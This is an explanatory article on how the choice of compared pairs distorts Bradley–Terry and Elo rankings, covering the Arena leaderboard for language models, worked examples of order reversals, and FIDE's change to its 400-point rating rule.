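# How the choice of compared pairs and opponents distorts pairwise model rankings

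## How pairwise comparisons become a ranking

A pairwise ranking orders competitors by the results of many two-way contests, so no one has to grade a competitor on an absolute scale. Chess players have been ranked this way for decades. Since 2023, the method has also become one of the main ways to rank large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Two models answer the same prompt, a person or another model picks the better answer, and a statistical fit turns thousands of these judgments into one score per model.

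The scores depend on the quality of the answers, but also on which models were compared, how often, and which results people chose to publish. Two models can swap places in the ranking because the mix of opponents changed, even if neither model did. Such a swap is called an order reversal.

### Battles and labelled pairs

Much of the public evidence comes from Arena, a website that Zheng, Sheng and colleagues introduced in *Chatbot Arena* (2023). LMSYS, the research collective that ran it, moved it to its own site in September 2024 (*Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). It was then called LMArena until January 2026, when it became Arena. By 22 November 2026, its main text ranking covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

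Each comparison on Arena is called a battle. A visitor types any prompt, and the site draws two models and shows their answers side by side, unnamed. The visitor votes for the better one, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until they can pick a winner. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that the platform asks for a choice because thousands of strangers would struggle to apply one grading scale consistently. The names appear only after the vote, and the site then draws two new models for the next response, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). Visitors can also compare two named models of their choice, but under the rules in Arena's *FAQ* those votes do not count towards the ranking.

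Developers also collect pairwise comparisons when they train models. A company has a model produce two responses to one prompt, such as a request to explain the tides to a child, and a labeller marks the better one. The company uses many of these labelled pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any response a number, and then adjusts the chatbot towards responses with high numbers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It compares single responses rather than whole models, but the same formula works for both, as Fang, Han and colleagues show in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind these rankings.

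### Why raw win rates mislead

The obvious way to rank models is by win rate. Suppose model X faces weak opponents in 80% of its battles and wins 80% of those. In the remaining 20%, it faces strong opponents and wins 40% of those. Its overall win rate is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%.

Model Y faces strong opponents more often. It wins 85% of its battles against weak opponents, which make up 20% of its battles, and 45% of its battles against strong opponents, which make up the other 80%. Its overall win rate is 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 45% = 53%.

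Y does better than X against both weak and strong opponents, yet its raw win rate is 19 percentage points lower. This gap is not due to chance and would remain even if each percentage came from a million battles. A model's raw win rate is the average of its win rates against weak and strong opponents, weighted by how often it faced each, and the schedule gave X and Y different weights. If each model had played half its battles against weak opponents and half against strong ones, X would have won 60% and Y 65%.

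*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Arena, objects that averaging results counts a win over a weak model the same as a win over a strong one. Averaging would be fair only if every model played every other, which requires a great many comparisons when there are hundreds of models.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual correction is older than computers. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in 1929, with a number for each player that he called *Spielstärke*, playing strength. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry worked it out again in 1952 for experiments in which people compare things two at a time, and it bears their names. Each model i gets one number, its Bradley–Terry score u_i, and the scores give the chance of every possible result:

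P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_i − u_j)))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring model a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. These chances depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change them, and one model's score can be set to zero.

In the formula, the logarithm of i's odds of beating j is u_i − u_j. So if the log-odds are 1 for A against B and 1 for B against C, they must be 2 for A against C. This property is called additivity, and real votes need not satisfy it.

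The scores have to come from the votes. Write w_ij for the number of battles in which i beat j. The log-likelihood of a set of scores is

ℓ(u) = Σ w_ij · ln P(i beats j)

where the sum runs over every winner i and loser j. It measures how well the scores would have predicted the results. A win to which the scores gave a 90% chance adds ln 0.9, about −0.1. A win to which they gave a 10% chance adds about −2.3. Maximum likelihood means choosing the scores that bring this sum as close to zero as it will go. For ties, Arena counts half a win and half a loss.

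Setting the slope of ℓ to zero shows that, at the maximum, each model's actual number of wins equals the number that the scores predict against the opponents it faced. A model can therefore have many wins over weak opponents without having a high score.

The earlier example, in which X and Y have 1,000 battles each, is simpler if the weak opponents are treated as one model W and the strong ones as one model S. With W's score fixed at 0, maximum likelihood gives scores of 1.40 for X, 1.66 for Y and 1.85 for S. Y now correctly ranks above X. The formula also predicts that Y would win about 56% of battles against X, although the two were never compared directly.

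| Pair | Battles | Observed win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against W | 800 | 80% | 80.2% |
| X against S | 200 | 40% | 39.0% |
| Y against W | 200 | 85% | 84.0% |
| Y against S | 800 | 45% | 45.2% |

The fitted win rates differ slightly from the observed ones because the model has only three free parameters to fit four win rates. The differences are largest for the pairs with the fewest battles. In this example, they are small and the models are ranked in the correct order.

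Most leaderboards report scores on the Elo scale, which comes from Arpad Elo's rating system for chess. The conversion multiplies a Bradley–Terry score by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, and adds a constant, so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Y's lead of 0.26 over X becomes 45 points. On 22 November 2026, the top model on Arena, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, was 7 points ahead of the next model. That lead is 0.04 on the Bradley–Terry scale, which gives Gemini 4 Carbon a 51% chance of beating the second-placed model.

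Chess federations, and Arena in its first months, updated Elo ratings after each game, moving both players' ratings in proportion to the gap between the actual and predicted results. Recent games therefore count more, and the order of play affects the ratings. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the results at once and ignores their order, which suits models that do not change. Arena's team switched to this method in the LMSYS post *Chatbot Arena* (December 2023).

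### Who met whom

A comparison graph has a dot for each model and a line between any two models that have met, labeled with the number of battles between them. For X and Y, the graph is a square with corners X, W, Y and S in that order. The lines from X to W and from Y to S are labeled 800, and the lines from W to Y and from S to X are labeled 200. The square has no diagonals because X never met Y and W never met S.

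The pair distribution is the share of all comparisons that falls on each pair. Each pair's share is its number of comparisons divided by the total of 2,000. In the square, the shares are 40% for X–W, 10% for W–Y, 40% for Y–S, 10% for S–X and 0% for the other two pairs.

The fit can compare X and Y only indirectly, along the sides of the square. Their results against W, the weak opponent, put Y ahead by 0.35, and their results against S put Y ahead by 0.20. The fitted lead of 0.26 falls between these two values, and the number of battles on each side of the square determines where. Because both values favour Y, no value between them could put X ahead. If no chain of battles connected two models, the votes could not be used to rank one against the other.

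Real graphs are much larger and less regular. Arena's 427 models form 90,951 possible pairs, which the fit summarises with 426 free numbers. Nine million votes average about 100 per pair, but they are spread unevenly. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2024 that the platform deliberately concentrated votes on models of similar strength, where the order was hardest to settle. Under its April 2026 policy, described in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena may select new and leading models more often than the rest.

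The actual pair distribution is partly an accidental result of such choices, so a publisher has to decide which distribution its scores should represent, called the target distribution. Chiang and colleagues weighted all pairs equally. In the square, that would give each of the six pairs a weight of one sixth, including the two that were never compared.

Much of the statistical theory takes the comparison graph as given. Fang and colleagues point out that this means assuming the choice of whom to compare is independent of the contestants' strength, and that in practice the two may be linked.

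### Three separate problems

A published order can be wrong because of random error. People disagree and votes are finite, so a second batch of votes on the same pairs would give slightly different scores. Arena therefore prints an interval next to each score. A few days before the count of 22 November, Arena's top model scored 1526 ± 10 on 4,273 votes, while a model in sixth place with 84,375 votes had an interval of ± 3.

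Arena also converts the intervals into a rank spread, the best and worst rank a model could hold given all the models' intervals. The leader's interval reached down to 1516, and only two other models had intervals extending above that, so its spread was 1 to 3. A model from the research institute Ai2 had only 819 votes and a score of 1321 ± 21, and its spread was 225 to 295. More votes shrink this kind of error, and the intervals give a fair idea of its size.

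The intervals don't show whether the fitted order depends on which pairs were sampled. If additivity held exactly, an uneven pair distribution would only make some scores less precise, because every route through the graph between two models would give the same score difference with enough votes. If additivity fails, different routes give different score differences, and the fitted scores are a compromise that changes with the pair distribution. Collecting ten times as many votes in the same proportions would then narrow the intervals, but the scores would still depend on those proportions.

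In late 2023, Arena began ranking two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 separately and rated the March version at 1201 and its June successor at 1152. The March version had been off the site since that summer, so it had never been compared with the models added later. Arena's team considered three explanations: the visitors and their prompts had changed, the missing opponents had made the comparison unfair, or people really did prefer the older version. The team restored the March version and compared it with other models again, including its successor. After about 1,000 new votes, its win rates were holding up. This is evidence against the missing opponents as the main cause, but it is weak evidence because the votes were spread over many opponents.

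Choosing which results to publish can also inflate a model's score. Suppose a developer submits ten equally good versions of a model under different code names and publishes only the highest score. Each score contains some random error, and the highest is probably too high. Singh and colleagues state this as an inequality in which the expected value of the highest of several noisy scores is greater than the expected value of any one of them.

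They class publishing only the best-scoring version as a breach of the unbiased sampling that Bradley–Terry scores require. That is reasonable, but it can blur the difference between selecting pairs and selecting results. A site chooses each pair before the visitor votes, whereas the developer chooses which version to publish after seeing the outcomes. The published score would therefore be too high even if the site had drawn all pairs evenly and the formula held exactly. If ten versions were equally good, fresh votes on the published one would remove the excess, but a fairer mix of opponents would not.

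## Why the fitted order can depend on which pairs were compared

When additivity fails, how often each pair is compared determines how much its results count in the fitted scores. Changing those frequencies can therefore change the order, even with unlimited votes.

Suppose that in the long run model A beats B 55% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. These rates are exact, with no random error. In Elo points, a 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of 34.9, 60% to a lead of 70.4, and 90% to a lead of 381.7. A single rating per model can't fit all three results, because the direct comparison puts A about 35 points ahead of B, while the comparisons with C put A about 311 points behind B (70.4 minus 381.7).

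### The balance condition

Write q_ij for the share of all comparisons that falls on the pair i and j, p_ij for the true rate at which i beats j, and σ(x) for 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the function in the Bradley–Terry formula. With very many votes, the log-likelihood per vote approaches

L(u) = Σ q_ij · [p_ij · ln σ(u_i − u_j) + (1 − p_ij) · ln σ(u_j − u_i)]

where the sum counts each pair once. The slope of ln σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), and the slope of ln σ(−x) is −σ(x). Raising u_i a little therefore changes the term for i and j at a rate of q_ij(p_ij − σ(u_i − u_j)). At the maximum, these rates add up to zero for every model i:

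Σ_j q_ij · (p_ij − σ(u_i − u_j)) = 0

The bracketed term is the gap between i's actual and predicted win rates against j. If a model does better than predicted against one opponent, it must do worse than predicted against another. Each gap is weighted by how often the two models were compared.

Under additivity, there are scores v for which p_ij = σ(v_i − v_j) on every pair. Setting u = v makes every bracket zero, so the condition holds whatever the shares q_ij are. If the comparison graph is connected, L has only one maximum (apart from adding the same constant to every score), so the fit must be v. In *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, Han, Luo and Xu (2026) prove a version of this in which the largest error in any score shrinks towards zero as the number of competitors grows, under general fixed schedules. Earlier proofs often needed a fairly homogeneous graph.

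Without additivity, some brackets stay different from zero, and the shares determine how they offset each other. Additivity does not have to fail widely for this to matter. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) gives a small example in which a Bradley–Terry model fits a table of preferences perfectly until one pair's preference is changed to 50–50. The fitted scores then become highly sensitive to how the pairs were sampled.

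### Six schedules for the same three models

Fix C's score at 0 and write a and b for the scores of A and B. If each pair gets a third of the comparisons, the shares cancel and the balance conditions for A and B become

σ(a − b) + σ(a) = 0.55 + 0.60 = 1.15

σ(b − a) + σ(b) = 0.45 + 0.90 = 1.35

The solution is a = 0.96 and b = 1.25, which ranks B 51 points above A, although A beats both of the other models. The fitted scores predict that A beats B 42.7% of the time, A beats C 72.3% of the time, and B beats C 77.7% of the time. Each prediction is off by 12.3 percentage points. A wins more often than predicted against B and less often than predicted against C, and the condition for A requires only that these two errors cancel.

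More battles between A and B pull the fit towards their direct result. Give A–B a share s, and give A–C and B–C a share w each. If A and B are tied at some score t, each should beat the other half the time, and the two conditions are

s · (0.55 − 0.50) = w · (σ(t) − 0.60)

s · (0.50 − 0.45) = w · (0.90 − σ(t))

The left sides are equal, so σ(t) is halfway between 0.60 and 0.90, at 0.75. Then 0.05s = 0.15w, so s = 3w. The tie occurs when A–B makes up 60% of the comparisons and the other two pairs make up 20% each. A leads when the A–B share is above 60%.

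| Share of A–B | Share of A–C | Share of B–C | Fitted order of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | B leads by 311 points |
| 10% | 45% | 45% | B leads by 170 points |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | B leads by 51 points |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | Tie |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | A leads by 21 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | A leads by 35 points |

The win rates are the same in every row. When A and B are never compared, the fit uses only their results against C, and it rates B far above A because B beats C 90% of the time and A only 60%. When B and C are never compared, B's best result is missing, and the fit ranks A above B, as in their direct comparisons.

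### Equal sampling ranks by average win rate

When all pairs are sampled equally, the shares cancel, so the sum of each model's win rates over its opponents must equal the sum of its predicted win rates. Adding an imaginary battle of each model against itself, which it wins half the time, adds one half to both sides. The predicted side is then the sum of σ(u_i − u_j) over every model j in the pool, including i, and this sum is the same increasing function of u_i for all models. A model with a higher average win rate must therefore have a higher score.

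In the example, B's average win rate is 67.5%, A's is 57.5% and C's is 25%, so B comes first. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, prove the rule for equal sampling and for a somewhat wider class of schedules, in which each model appears at its own rate and the schedule draws the two sides of a battle independently. All models then face the same mix of opponents, and the order follows their average win rates against this mix.

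Ranking alternatives by their average chance of beating the others is called the Borda count in voting theory. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) finds that the fitted scores also produce this ranking when votes depend on a variable the model leaves out, such as who is voting.

B ranks first under equal sampling because it is the model most likely to beat an opponent drawn at random from the pool, so its rank is not simply a mistake, even though A wins every head-to-head. A reader who wants to know which of A and B people prefer needs the direct comparison. The Borda ranking also depends on which models are in the pool. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that near-copies of a competitor can shift Elo ratings. If the pool held five identical copies of B, with all pairs still equally sampled, A and the copies of B would have equal average win rates, and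 if it held six, A would lead.

How a publisher treats ties also changes the weights. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) considers models that answer the same questions, where one model beats another if it is right and the other is wrong. Even with unlimited data, a Bradley–Terry fit to these decisive results need not rank the models by accuracy. Pairs of models that are usually both right or both wrong produce few decisive results, so they count for less even if every pair answered the same number of questions. Counting each tie as half a win removes this difference in weight. Each model's win rate over another is then one half plus half the difference between their accuracies, so the fit ranks the models by accuracy when all pairs are sampled equally.

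Some wrong orders cannot be fixed by any schedule of comparisons. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes three programs for controlling a robot, each scored from 0 to 1 on every attempt. An erratic program scores 1 in 70% of attempts and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.7. A steadier one scores 0.8 or 0.9 with equal probability, for an average of 0.85, but loses 70% of its battles with the erratic program. The third scores 1 in 30% of attempts and 0 otherwise, and with ties broken at random, each of the other two beats it 70% of the time. The fit therefore ranks the erratic program first, and more data only increases confidence in that order. Changing the mix of pairs could at most produce a tie between the erratic and steadier programs. Battles record only which program did better, not by how much, so they cannot recover an order based on average scores.

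### Consistent voters, inconsistent totals

Additivity can fail even if every voter is consistent. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes votes from many people who each follow their own Bradley–Terry model. Pooling the votes mixes these models, and a single set of scores may not fit the result. Analysts cannot sort the voters into groups first when voters are anonymous and may vote only once.

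The win rates of A, B and C can arise in this way. Suppose 19 of every 35 voters almost always choose A, perhaps because they like its terse style. The other 16 dislike the style and choose A over B only once in 64 battles, and A over C once in 8. Both groups prefer B to C nine times in ten. Within each group, the log-odds add up as the formula requires. In the pooled votes, A beats B in 19/35 + 16/35 × 1/64 = 55% of battles, and A beats C in 19/35 + 16/35 × 1/8 = 60%.

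A's win rate hardly depends on its opponent, because most votes on A reflect its style. B and C share a style, so voters compare them on quality, and nearly all see the same difference. A single scale can't represent both patterns. On that scale, A's narrow win over C implies that C is almost as good as A, and B's wide win over C implies that B is much better than C.

### Transitive does not mean additive

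A set of results is transitive if, whenever i usually beats j and j usually beats k, i also usually beats k. A cycle breaks this rule, as in rock–paper–scissors. A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, so their results are transitive and the obvious order is A, B, C. But the results still fail additivity, which depends on the size of each win as well as on who won.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states an exact test for additivity on any connected comparison graph. Scores that match every pair exist only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop. Going from A to B to C and back to A, the log-odds are 0.20, 2.20 and −0.41, which add up to 1.99. Statisticians use the term "cyclic component" for the part of the log-odds that no scores can represent. The term is confusing because this component can be large even when the models' wins don't form a cycle, as here.

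Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, study a family of three-player cases. Player 1 beats each of the others with probability γ, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ. Both probabilities are above one half, so player 1 should rank first. With all pairs counted equally, however, the fit puts player 2 first when γ is close to one half and δ is close to 1. By the average-win-rate rule, the order reverses exactly when δ exceeds 3γ − 1, because player 1's win rates add up to 2γ and player 2's to 1 − γ + δ. For example, if γ is 55%, the order reverses for any δ above 65%.

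Their remedy gives each player a second number that measures how consistently the player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. This is enough to rank the family correctly, but it uses twice as many numbers, and if the results contain cycles, the two numbers are harder to read as a ranking.

Strong stochastic transitivity is a weaker condition than additivity but a stronger one than plain transitivity. It requires that if i ranks above j, then i does at least as well as j against every opponent. Additive results always meet this condition, but the results for A, B and C do not, because A ranks above B but has a much lower win rate against C. When the condition holds, a higher-ranked model cannot have a lower average win rate, so equal sampling gives the right order.

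Other schedules can still reverse the order. Tang and colleagues construct an example with five players that satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. Player 2 beats player 3 60% of the time and does at least as well as player 3 against everyone else. Only four pairs play, 1–2, 2–4, 4–5 and 5–3, and each pair plays a quarter of the games. Player 2 beats player 4 70% of the time, player 4 beats player 5 51% of the time, and player 3 beats player 5 99% of the time. The fitted scores are 4.60 for player 3 and 0.89 for player 2, so player 3 leads by about 644 Elo points despite being weaker.

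Player 2 would also beat player 5 in 99% of games, but the two never meet. Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 games under this schedule and computed intervals by resampling the results, a method that Arena has also used. The interval was 0.72 to 1.17 for player 2 and 4.18 to 4.68 for player 3. Intervals this far apart would normally suggest that the order is secure. But the order is wrong, and the error can't be detected from the results, because the four pairs form a chain with no loop and the scores therefore match every observed win rate exactly.

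### A least-squares approximation

For win rates close to one half, the balance condition turns into a familiar calculation. Near zero, σ(x) is approximately 1/2 + x/4. Write ℓ_ij for the log-odds that i beats j. Replacing both p_ij and the predicted win rate with this approximation gives

Σ_j q_ij · (ℓ_ij − (u_i − u_j)) = 0

These are the equations for a weighted least-squares fit, in which the scores minimise the sum of q_ij(ℓ_ij − (u_i − u_j))² over all pairs. Geometrically, the fit projects the observed log-odds onto the nearest set of additive log-odds, where the pair distribution determines how distance is measured. Xing proves that the error in this approximation is of the order of the cube of the log-odds.

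His example has three responses with true values of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. Every majority favours the better response. With equal sampling and C's score fixed at 0, the equations for A and B are

2a − b = 2ε

2b − a = 4ε

so a = 8ε/3 and b = 10ε/3, and B ranks above A. The reversal does not depend on ε being tiny. Xing finds the same order from the exact equations at ε = 0.4, where A beats each of the others about 60% of the time and B beats C about 88% of the time.

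Xing attributes such log-odds to limited attention. Each comparison has a multiplier for how much of the true difference a labeller notices. A is better than C by 2 and better than B by 1, but if labellers notice half as much of the difference between A and C as they do of the difference between A and B, both comparisons have log-odds of ε. A near-even vote can therefore mean that two responses are about equally good or that an important flaw is hard to see, and votes alone are not enough to tell which.

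The approximation also gives a simple formula for the effect of the schedule on three models. Let S be the sum of the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A. The fitted lead of A over B is

ℓ_AB − S · (1/q_AB) / (1/q_AB + 1/q_AC + 1/q_BC)

The fit spreads the discrepancy S over the three pairs in amounts inversely proportional to each pair's share of the comparisons. A rarely sampled pair therefore gets most of S, and the fitted scores match that pair worst. In Xing's example S is 5ε, and with equal sampling each pair gets a third of it, which turns A's direct lead of ε into a deficit of 2ε/3. For the earlier win rates of 55%, 60% and 90%, the formula puts B 81 points ahead under equal sampling. B's exact lead is 51 points, and the formula overstates it because 90% is too far from one half for the formula to be accurate.

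### How far real comparisons depart from additivity

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight data sets, which included chess, tennis, Go and 1,493,621 Arena battles among 129 models. They randomly split each data set in half and used one half to build two extra predictors of the results in the other. If a Bradley–Terry model with fixed scores had generated the data, these predictors could improve the fit only by chance. The test rejected the model on all eight data sets, with a p-value of 0.001 for Arena.

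On the Arena data, the first pair of predictors did not lead to a rejection, so the researchers built another pair from a model that allows cycles. The second attempt makes the resulting p-value of 0.001 weaker evidence. A separate test, with predictors based only on earlier battles, rejected the model being tested far more strongly, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. However, a test on 1.5 million votes can detect a departure from the model too small to matter, and a change in visitors or prompts over time could also cause a rejection.

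They also compared predictions from Elo ratings with those from a system that gives each competitor several numbers and can represent cycles. On Arena, the average prediction loss was 0.6607 for Elo and 0.6611 for the more flexible system, where lower is better and a coin flip scores 0.693. Predicting from each pair's own past record gave 0.6619. Arena's models had about 23,000 battles each on average, so the flexible methods had enough data, but there was little for them to find beyond what Elo already captured. On the card game Hearthstone, which also has many games per competitor, the flexible system did better than Elo, with 0.6847 against 0.6898.

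Bertrand and colleagues found larger departures in some games. They took tables of win rates from many games, hid 20% of the entries and predicted them from the rest. Their method, which gives each player two numbers, generally predicted the hidden entries better than Elo, with the largest gains in games known for cycles, such as simplified poker. In elite online chess, the fitted pattern was fully transitive once they kept only pairs with more than 80 games. StarCraft II looked less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

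Xing made the most direct measurement on language models. He started with 57,477 Arena battles between 64 models, dropped the ties and kept pairs with at least 100 remaining votes, which left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The cyclic component made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds, weighted by votes. Random error alone produces some cyclic component, so Xing simulated 2,000 data sets in which the fitted Bradley–Terry model was exactly true. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these data sets and reached the observed 4.2% in only 0.8% of them.

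The excess over random error is therefore real but small. The cyclic share for A, B and C under equal sampling is 26%, so that example is far more extreme than the average Arena pair. The evidence also depends on how ties are counted. When Xing counted them as half wins, as Arena does, the p-value on the same pairs rose to 0.06. His data covered only 74 of the 496 possible pairs among the 32 models and don't show how the other 422 would have turned out.

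A small departure from additivity can still matter when scores are close. After a rough correction for random error, Xing estimates that the best-fitting scores lose 0.0013 bits of information per comparison. He also shows that this loss, measured in natural units, is about one eighth of the average squared departure in log-odds. Together, these results imply a typical departure of about 0.085 for a pair, or 15 Elo points. Changing how often each pair is compared would usually move a score by less than that, because each score averages over many opponents. But only 7 points separated Arena's top two models in November 2026. If today's votes depart from additivity as much as the older votes behind this estimate, the choice of pairs could plausibly change the order of models that close, but it is very unlikely to change the order of models 100 points apart.

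### When the fitted order is right anyway

Tang and colleagues also make the best case for one-number ratings. On seven of their eight data sets, Elo or a close relative predicted results better than the more flexible methods, even though the tests had rejected the Bradley–Terry model on all of them. In most of these data sets, each player had only tens or hundreds of games. With so few games, a method that has many numbers to estimate makes large errors while it learns, and these outweigh the error from a slightly wrong formula. In their simulations, methods that predicted better also tended to put more pairs in the right order.

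This is a good reason not to replace Bradley–Terry scores with a more elaborate method when votes are scarce, but the scores can still depend on which pairs were compared. As the five-player example shows, they can predict results well for the pairs that met and still rank other pairs in the wrong order.

The guarantee for equal sampling requires strong stochastic transitivity and requires all competitors to face the same mix of opponents. Arena's data did not meet the second condition. Tang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between the ratings of the two models in a battle, so strong models met strong opponents more often than they would if the two models were drawn independently. Reweighting the votes can correct the mix of opponents for pairs that have met, but it cannot make strong stochastic transitivity hold, because that is a property of the models and voters.

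The balance condition also guarantees, for any schedule, that the fitted lead of i over j lies between the smallest and largest sums of observed log-odds along chains of compared pairs from i to j. For the lower bound, a chain can be built from i by moving from one model to another it was compared with whenever the first model's fitted lead over the second is at least as large as its observed lead. If no such chain reached j, the models reached would have done better than predicted in every pair that links them to the rest. But when the balance conditions for the reached models are added up, the gaps between observed and predicted results within the group cancel, so the gaps with the rest must add up to zero. This is impossible if they are all positive, so some chain reaches j, and its sum is no larger than the fitted lead. The same argument in reverse gives a chain whose sum is at least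 as large as the fitted lead.

If every chain between i and j puts i ahead, no weighting of those pairs can put j ahead. In the first example, B leads C by 382 points directly and by 36 points through A. A leads C by 70 points directly and by 417 points through B. C therefore finishes last under every connected schedule, and only the order of A and B can change.

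## Weak opponents and single baseline opponents

A model that mostly meets weak opponents wins most of its battles. If the Bradley–Terry formula is correct, these wins do not raise its score on average. If the formula is wrong for uneven pairs, facing weak opponents can raise or lower a strong model's score, depending on the direction of the error.

### What an easy win is worth

In the fit, a model with a 400-point lead over its opponent needs ten wins to make up for one loss. If the model is truly 400 points better, it wins ten times for every loss on average, so its score stays the same on average.

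Easy wins also provide little information about the winner. Statisticians measure the information in a battle as p(1 − p), where p is the stronger model's chance of winning, so it is greatest when each model is equally likely to win. After n battles between two models, the standard error of the fitted rating difference (the typical size of its random error) is about 173.7/√(n · p(1 − p)) Elo points.

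| True lead | Chance of winning | Information per battle | Battles for a standard error of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.25 | 1,200 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 0.183 | 1,650 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 0.083 | 3,650 |
| 600 | 96.9% | 0.030 | 10,200 |
| 800 | 99.0% | 0.010 | 30,800 |

A battle between equally strong models gives about 25 times as much information about their score difference as one across an 800-point gap. If a model is 800 points better than its only opponent, it has a 37% chance of winning 100 battles in a row, in which case maximum likelihood gives no finite score. With one loss in 100, the fitted lead is 798 points, and with two it is 676, so a single upset can change the score by more than 100 points.

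### Random votes lower a strong model's score

Suppose that 5% of votes are coin flips, perhaps from visitors who click without reading. A model with a true win probability of p then has a long-run win rate of 0.95p + 0.025. A true lead of 200 points is measured as 188, a lead of 400 as 361, and a lead of 800 as 579. A model that wins every vote that isn't a coin flip gets 97.5% of the total, so no measured lead can exceed 636 points in the long run.

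This compression penalises strong models that meet weak opponents. Suppose model M is 400 points better than a weak model W, and models X and Y are both 400 points better than M. X meets only M, Y meets only W, and M and W also meet each other. The fit puts M 361 points above W and X 361 points above M, so X is 722 points above W. It puts Y only 579 points above W, about 140 points below X.

Y's apparent lead over W cannot exceed 636 points, so under this schedule Y ranks below X however good it is. If Y met both M and W, its score would fall between the two values and would drop as the share of battles against W grew.

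### The 400-point rule in chess

Strong chess players had the opposite experience, because the rating rules understated how often they beat weak opponents. Under the regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, a player's expected score depends on the difference between the two players' ratings. For years, any difference above 400 points counted as exactly 400, so the stronger player's expected score never exceeded 92%. For players who have reached 2400, the rating change after each game is 10 times the actual score minus the expected score. A top player therefore gained at least 10 × (1 − 0.92) = 0.8 points from every win.

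In September 2025, the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, won all 11 of his games at the Louisiana and Iowa state championships. None of his opponents was rated above 2250, according to Chess.com's *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025). He gained 0.8 rating points per win, for a total of 8.8, which was rounded to nine. He was trying to complete the 40 games he needed to qualify by rating for the Candidates Tournament, which decides who challenges the world champion.

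FIDE then changed the rule for the roughly 70 players rated 2650 and above, effective 1 October. Their expected scores now depend on the full rating gap. FIDE's table puts the expected score at 100% for gaps above 735 points, so the higher-rated player gains nothing from a win and loses five points for a draw. FIDE's chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, said Nakamura had triggered the change but was not the only reason for it. He said at least five other players in this group had regularly entered events full of very weak opponents, often rated 700 to 1,000 points below them (Hindustan Times, *Triggered by Nakamura's desperate attempt, what does FIDE's rating system change mean*, 2025).

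The best evidence on whether the old 400-point rule was too generous comes from the chess statistician Jeff Sonas, quoted in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025). Sonas looked at 199 games between January 2022 and April 2023 in which players rated 2600 to 2799 faced opponents rated below 2000. The stronger players scored 96.5%, which makes 12.5 points a typical result over 13 games. With the cap, the expected score for those 13 games is about 12, so the player gains about five rating points. Without the cap, it is close to 13, so the player loses about five rating points with the same results.

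The old rule's predicted win rate, 92%, was therefore too low, and the new rule's, nearly 100%, is too high. The actual figure was about 96.5%. A strong player gains rating from weak opponents when the prediction is too low and loses rating when it is too high. With only seven points dropped in 199 games, the long-run rate could easily be 95% or 98%, but it is unlikely to be as low as 92%.

Nakamura soon lost 3.4 rating points under the new rule despite winning an event in Canada with 5.5 points out of 6 (*Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10*, 2025). If all six opponents were rated more than 400 points below him, he would have lost 0.2 under the old rule.

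Bartłomiej Macieja, a former Polish champion, objected that the Elo formula underestimates weak players when the rating gap is large, so the change would make top players lose points on average. Sonas's figures support him. According to TarjeiJS in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points*, Sutovsky acknowledged that FIDE had run no simulations but argued that it did not need them. Sonas did not strongly object to the change, but he disliked the jump at 2650, where one player gains five points and a slightly higher-rated player loses five for the same results. He suggested a cap of 500 or 600 points instead, which would set the highest expected score at 96% or 98%.

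In *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025), grandmaster David Howell proposes leaving the formula alone and setting a minimum average rating for the opponents of anyone trying to qualify for the Candidates. This would limit the choice of opponents where the incentive to exploit it was strongest. FIDE has since removed that incentive by dropping the rating place from qualification for the 2028 tournament, according to Hindustan Times' *Fide does away with rating spot for Candidates 2028*.

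Since December 2024, FIDE's rules for rapid and blitz chess have instead left a game unrated if the players' ratings differ by 600 points or more and either player is above 2600 (FIDE, 2024). This discards the results for which the formula works worst. It loses little information, because a game across a 600-point gap provides only about an eighth as much as a game between equals.

### Learning the win curve from the results

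The Bradley–Terry formula fixes the curve that converts a score difference into a win rate. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, proposes learning this curve along with the scores. The method starts with ordinary Bradley–Terry scores and sorts the compared pairs by score difference. It then fits their win rates with a curve that may be flat in places but never falls as the difference grows. For example, if one pair 300 points apart has a win rate of 90% and another pair 350 points apart has a win rate of 86%, the curve gives both the average, 88%. The method then adjusts the scores to suit the curve, refits the curve, and repeats these two steps.

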